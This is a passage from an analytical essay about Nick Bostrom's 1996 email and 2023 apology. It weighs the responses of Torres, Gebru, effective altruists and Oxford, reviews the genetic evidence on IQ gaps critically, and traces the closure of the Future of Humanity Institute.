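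Of the two texts, "Transhumanist Values" is the weaker evidence about Bostrom. He had defined racism in the 1996 email as ill will, so he could have condemned racism in "Transhumanist Values" while still believing that black people are less intelligent. That belief is harder to reconcile with the other text, which condemns racialist assumptions as well as ill will. That condemnation is the closest his published work comes to retracting the email's claim, although it is made on behalf of transhumanists in general and doesn't mention IQ.

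### Whether the seven ideologies belong together

The personal connections are easy to document. Bostrom was an active Extropian in the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher David Pearce, and later founded the Future of Humanity Institute. Many of the effective altruists who first took up longtermism were affiliated with that institute, according to *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an article in Radical Philosophy. Eliezer Yudkowsky also came from the Extropians and went on to found LessWrong, the website around which rationalism formed. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and treats the next three ideologies as variations on it. Grouping the first four ideologies in the acronym together is therefore fairly easy to defend.

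Effective altruism fits the bundle less well because it began with a focus on global poverty. The strongest evidence that it shares the bundle's preoccupation with IQ comes from Carla Cremer, a former member. She described a metric the Centre for Effective Altruism tested to score people's potential value. A candidate with an IQ of 100 lost points, and only an IQ above 120 could earn any. This is a crude way to judge a person, and it helps explain why critics compare it to the work of eugenicists, who also sorted people by IQ. However, the Centre was deciding whom to invest in, rather than who should have children.

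In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the effective altruist magazine Asterisk, Brennan doubts that the label explains anything about Silicon Valley. Brennan objects that Gebru and Torres treat people who disagree with one another as a single movement, and that Torres takes philosophers' thought experiments out of context. Brennan also sees nothing sinister in the hope for a vastly better world, which atheists have held since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933.

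James Hughes and Eli Sennesh were harsher, calling TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that combines philosophies with incompatible tenets. Hughes has a stake in the matter, since he and Bostrom co-founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which published the criticism on its blog. "Conspiracy theory" is also the wrong name for a claim about memberships and donations that are mostly public. The point about incompatible tenets is better, since extropians wanted free markets, not governments, to steer the future, and effective altruism doesn't require that view.

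Gebru and Torres answer that their claim is about the ideas that drive the race for AGI. They acknowledge that not everyone associated with that race subscribes to these worldviews, and that many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to such views. This is a sensible position, but if a person can belong to the bundle's circles without accepting its ideas, then belonging to them is poor evidence of what that person believes about race or anything else.

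Scholars disagree about the paper. The philosopher Seth Lazar has called TESCREAL "highly polemical" and complained that it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". Others have built on the idea. In *Predatory Data* (2025), Anita Say Chan traces the data collection methods of today's technology companies back to those of the eugenicists. She discussed the book with Gebru and Torres at an event held by the research institute Data & Society.

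Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, take the eugenic lineage as given and use it to explain why research on AI safety neglects racism. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on safety, eight mentioned race and none made it central.

Their figures don't test that explanation, however, and their sorting method partly produced the result. Each paper could belong to only one category. They defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, and safety as research on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe, so a paper mainly about racial discrimination would normally have counted as ethics. It is more informative that the safety papers rarely mentioned race even in passing, but a narrow definition of safety could explain that just as well as a eugenic inheritance could.

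## How Oxford, effective altruists and other commentators judged the apology

The apology clearly shows that Bostrom had changed his mind about manners. In 1996 he enjoyed repugnant phrasing and spent days defending the word "stupid". In 2023 he called such emails "idiotic and offensive" and recommended thoughtful engagement with the arguments instead of sloganeering. But he reported no change of mind about intelligence, so readers had to infer his 2023 views on it from his tone and from what he left out.

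### Torres's test

In Truthdig, Torres writes that a person making a good apology must make a clear and compelling case that they understand why their words or deeds were wrong or harmful, and that they are sincerely sorry. They must also take concrete steps to put things right. Torres calls this an "active" apology and considers Bostrom's "passive in the extreme".

Torres is right about the first requirement. Bostrom strongly condemned the email but never explained what was wrong with it beyond the slur and the offensiveness, or mentioned anyone it might have hurt. Outside the email itself, the word "black" occurs in his statement only in the name of a charity. He did write that unequal schooling and health care are unfair, but that was not a wrong he had committed.

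Bostrom's remorse is harder to judge. He apologised twice and wrote that he recoils when he reads the email. He also opened with his fear of a smear campaign, and Torres concluded from this that he cared about public relations rather than morality. He could easily have cared about both, since people who are ashamed of an old letter usually also fear that someone will publish it. The timing shows only that he would probably not have raised the matter unprompted.

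Torres also quotes a remark Bostrom added to his website, that the world sometimes seems to distract us from what matters by buzzing around our ears "like a swarm of bloodthirsty mosquitos". Torres takes the mosquitos to be Bostrom's critics, with the caveat "so far as I can tell". That reading is plausible given when Bostrom wrote the remark. If it is right, the remark shows that he resented his critics, but he could still have regretted the email.

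As for concrete steps, Bostrom listed his donations. Some of the charities work on the causes of inequality he named, but he had given the money over many years for other reasons, and he promised nothing new. The Editorial Board compared the list to saying "I have Black friends". This is a little harsh, because he had supported these charities before anyone confronted him with the email. His donations are evidence of good will, but they don't remedy the email.

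The apology therefore does badly on Torres's test, but the test measures how well someone apologises rather than what they believe. A person may apologise clumsily for an opinion they abandoned decades ago, or apologise well, with an adviser's help, for one they still hold.

### The claim about intelligence

Several journalists objected that Bostrom had not clearly rejected the claim about black people's intelligence. The Editorial Board agreed with him that the slur was repulsive, but pointed out that the claim was repulsive too and that he hedged on it. The Daily Beast had noticed the same omission. The Oxford Blue, a student newspaper, reported that he refused to comment on whether differences in cognitive capacity are genetic.

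The objection is correct, since Bostrom never withdrew the claim. Some of the journalists, however, read more into his words than they support. The Oxford Blue reported him as saying that there might be a disparity between white and black people, but the sentence it paraphrased does not name any race. The Editorial Board concluded that he still thinks black people may be less intelligent. He may, but he could also have avoided the subject because he had no settled opinion, or because he feared that anything he wrote would make things worse.

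Bostrom's critics and defenders often argued about different claims, because the email's example sentence can mean several things. It can mean only that black people score lower on IQ tests on average. In the United States this was a mainstream finding in 1996, when an American Psychological Association committee put the gap between black and white Americans at about 15 points and thought it might be narrowing. (Bostrom compared black people with "mankind in general", a comparison that American scores can't support.) The sentence can also mean that black people are less able, which is what "stupid" conveys, or that they are less able by nature. Bostrom could have accepted the test results, withdrawn the insult and said there was no good evidence for a genetic explanation.

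The committee wrote in 1996 that there was "certainly no such support for a genetic interpretation", though it found little direct support for cultural explanations either. Geneticists have since learned far more about the genes that influence test scores, but they still have no good evidence that genes explain the gap. Genes account for much of the variation among people who grow up in similar conditions, but that doesn't explain a difference between groups who grow up in different ones. If a farmer sows the same mixed seed in a rich field and a poor field, genes will explain much of the variation in height within each field, but the soil will explain the difference in average height between the fields.

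Researchers can't settle the matter by counting the relevant genetic variants in each group, either. They have identified those variants mostly in people of European ancestry, and predictions based on them are much less accurate for people of African ancestry. The predictions also pick up some effects of family and surroundings. So geneticists can't rule out every genetic contribution, in either direction, but they have found no reason to believe that one accounts for the gap.

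Bostrom reasonably left the question to people with more knowledge, given the limits of his own expertise, but doing so gave a misleading picture of the science. He didn't need to be a geneticist to report that the evidence for a genetic explanation is poor, and his email gave readers a particular reason to want to hear that from him.

### How effective altruists divided

On 12 January 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs effective altruism's main online forum, condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" and wrote that effective altruism is based on the belief that all people count equally (Hashim, 2023, *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email*). An anonymous effective altruist objected that this made it sound as if Bostrom had said that black people count for less. The objection is fair, because Bostrom had made an insulting claim about ability and, in the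 same email, denied thinking that black people deserve bad treatment. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist website LessWrong, replied the next morning that the Centre had confidently made a wrong claim and pretended to speak for a community it did not represent accurately.

In a personal response, Habiba Islam called the apology cowardly. She thought Bostrom had written defensively, dwelling on the age of the email, what others had posted to the list and the people who might smear him. She objected not only to the slur but also to his discussing race and intelligence without any sensitivity to what people had done with such ideas, and cited the roughly 60,000 sterilisations under American eugenics programmes. This second criticism is truer of the email than of the apology, in which he did mention racist atrocities, though he did so when discussing eugenics and not in the paragraph where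 he left the genetic question open.

Others on the forum found the apology reasonable. Some argued that a community devoted to finding the truth must let people say that they don't know. One commenter, a Nigerian living in Britain, wrote that the affair had slightly raised their opinion of Bostrom, because he had not compromised his "epistemic integrity" by professing more palatable views than he held. This defence is awkward because it assumes that Bostrom privately holds a less palatable view, as Torres suspects. The commenter differs from Torres mainly in admiring him for not hiding it. Bostrom is easier to defend if he really had no opinion about the genetic question, since a confident denial would then have been insincere, but he could still have taken back the sentence about stupidity.

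Forum votes favoured the apology's defenders. On the morning of 13 January, two comments that called the apology reasonable had 65 points each, among the highest scores in the discussion. In an undated copy of the Centre's post, the condemnation has 5 points and Habryka's reply has 177. Votes are anonymous, so they may reflect opinions that people would not express publicly. One participant argued that it was riskier to praise the apology in public than to criticise it.

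The forum gives established users' votes more weight and subtracts votes against from votes for, so the scores don't show how many people held each view. A score of 5 can mean that few people voted or that many disagreed. Some of those who upvoted Habryka may simply have disliked an institution speaking on their behalf. The votes show that Bostrom had substantial support among the forum's active users, but not what most effective altruists thought, and people who found the discussion too upsetting to follow didn't vote.

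By March 2023 the argument had shifted to whether Bostrom should run an institute. *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI*, posted anonymously on 4 March, proposed that he give up the directorship but keep his professorship. It seemed to the post's author that Bostrom had shown the apology to nobody beforehand, since any colleague or communications professional would have caught its faults. A former employee of the institute agreed and called the lack of vetting "pretty disqualifying". The post has 91 points in an undated copy of the Centre for Effective Altruism's statement, which lists posts that link to the statement. Habryka disagreed with the proposal. He credited Bostrom with making the institute a place where people followed ideas honestly, and would rather have seen it close than continue under someone who wanted it for prestige.

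If Bostrom consulted nobody about the apology, he showed poor judgement as a director, but the apology is then better evidence of what he thought. The hedging in the paragraph on genetics was probably his own, since a press officer would probably have deleted that paragraph or replaced it with a flat denial.

### Thorstad on the Extropians and Manifest

David Thorstad, a philosopher who writes a blog critical of effective altruism, wrote in January 2023 that the email was not an isolated incident. He said that Bostrom could not possibly have been unaware of other racist and sexist episodes among the Extropians, and that many former Extropians now hold high positions in effective altruism. "Could not possibly" is too strong, because the list was busy and Bostrom says he posted only occasionally, but his description of the list in the apology suggests that he knew what it was like.

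Thorstad later wrote a series about "human biodiversity", which Gaensbauer (2024) describes in *Human Biodiversity (Part 4)* as a modern form of race science that has interested some prominent thinkers in or near the movement. Thorstad has also tracked speakers at Manifest, a forecasting conference with ties to effective altruists and rationalists. According to him, the organisers invited the writer Richard Hanania to speak in 2023, turned his talk into a book signing after protests, and invited him back the next year as a special guest. Thorstad names five guests or speakers for 2024, and three speakers each for 2025 and 2026.

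This is evidence that the organisers kept inviting such people after the public row over Bostrom's email, and it supports Torres's claim that parts of the community tolerate them. It's weak evidence about effective altruists in general, some of whom publicly objected to the invitations. It isn't evidence about Bostrom, who is not on Thorstad's list.

### Oxford's investigation

According to Cherwell, an Oxford spokesperson said that the university and the Faculty of Philosophy were investigating the matter but condemned "in the strongest terms possible" the views Bostrom had expressed in the email. In a statement on 13 January, the Faculty affirmed academic freedom of speech, said that it had no room for hate speech, and rejected "both the views themselves and the abhorrent language". It referred to views that had come to light in the email and in the "recent apology", so it seems to have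 objected to part of the apology too.

The chair of the Faculty Board emailed the statement to all philosophy students, told them where to find support and planned a meeting about racial equity. Two students told Cherwell why they needed more. Joyce Ekakoro, a philosophy, politics and economics student, said that Bostrom's email had "tainted" her time at Oxford. Deborah Ogunnoiki, a classicist who described herself as a black philosophy student, found it terrifying that someone who might have taught her, or taught her teachers, would casually suggest that her race made her less intelligent. She felt that the department was protecting Bostrom more than its black students. Both students described harm that Bostrom left out of his apology, though their accounts don't show what he believed in 2023.

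On 10 August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him or his views racist, and that it considered his apology sincere. Bostrom posted an excerpt of this finding below the apology on his website, with at least one passage cut. No fuller text appears to be public.

The finding deserves weight because the investigators could question Bostrom and had already shown they were willing to condemn him. They also seem to have heard more from him than he published. They judged his acknowledgement of "the distress your actions caused" to be sincere, but his published apology contains no such acknowledgement. They also mentioned that he had begun a process of reflection and "self-education". If he did tell them more, he came closer to meeting Torres's first and third requirements in private than in public.

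But the excerpt doesn't include the university's definition of a racist view, or show whether anyone asked Bostrom if he still thought black people probably have a lower average IQ. If the investigators defined racism as narrowly as he had in the email, they could have cleared him without answering the question Torres and the journalists were asking.

### Whether Bostrom faced consequences

Gebru wrote in May 2023 that "we knew there would be ZERO consequences", and complained that The New York Times had profiled Bostrom within weeks of Oxford students' protests. She was wrong about the consequences. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a chapter of a book about people who work on catastrophic risks, reports that Oxford suspended Bostrom during its investigation and forbade him to contact his colleagues or work for the Future of Humanity Institute. The investigation lasted until August, so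 he was almost certainly suspended when Gebru posted, though she may well not have known.

Jonas Sandbrink, the last full-time researcher on biological risks at Bostrom's institute, resigned, citing Bostrom's "careless attitude" towards social justice and basic human decency. The acting director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was "profoundly disappointed" that Bostrom had not clearly disavowed race science.

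Gebru had a better case about Bostrom's public standing. Newspapers kept profiling him, researchers kept citing him, and he returned to his post after the investigation. If by "consequences" she meant a loss of authority in the field, he largely avoided them.

### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024, eight months after it had cleared Bostrom. Torres believes the email, on top of earlier problems, led to the closure. The institute's staff trace the trouble to late 2020, when the university froze its hiring and fundraising, about two years before Torres found the email. The anonymous post that asked Bostrom to step down also dates the hiring freeze to years before the apology, though its author had no wish to excuse him.

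People disagree about who was to blame for the freeze. Staff complained of a slow and hostile bureaucracy. Sandberg recalled that an institute administrator had jokingly invented a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails needed to get one small, already approved grant paid into the institute's account. Others blamed Bostrom. When Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021, he wrote to Bostrom criticising him for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. By June 2022 the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size.

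Bostrom told Ough that Oxford said it closed the institute because it lacked the capacity to manage it. He asked whether the email had played any part, and says the university told him it had not. Oxford has not contradicted him, but it gave no specific reason in public. The chair of the Faculty declined to speak to Ough, whose account relies mainly on people from the institute.

The freeze shows that the email did not start the institute's decline, but Torres claims only that it was the last of several causes. The email could have hastened the closure even if nobody at Oxford closed the institute because of it. In those years senior staff were looking for a way out, including a move to the Faculty of Physics. Ough reports that while Bostrom was suspended, the university would not discuss the institute's future with his staff because that was a matter for the director, whom it had barred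 from contacting them. At the institute's farewell gathering, Toby Ord called its death "over-determined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

Bostrom told Ough in 2024 that the closure was a relief and that he'd had his "fill of academia". When Ough asked how running the institute had changed him, he said he had become humbler about how little people know of the big picture. He doesn't appear to have said anything more in public about the email's claim that black people are less intelligent.
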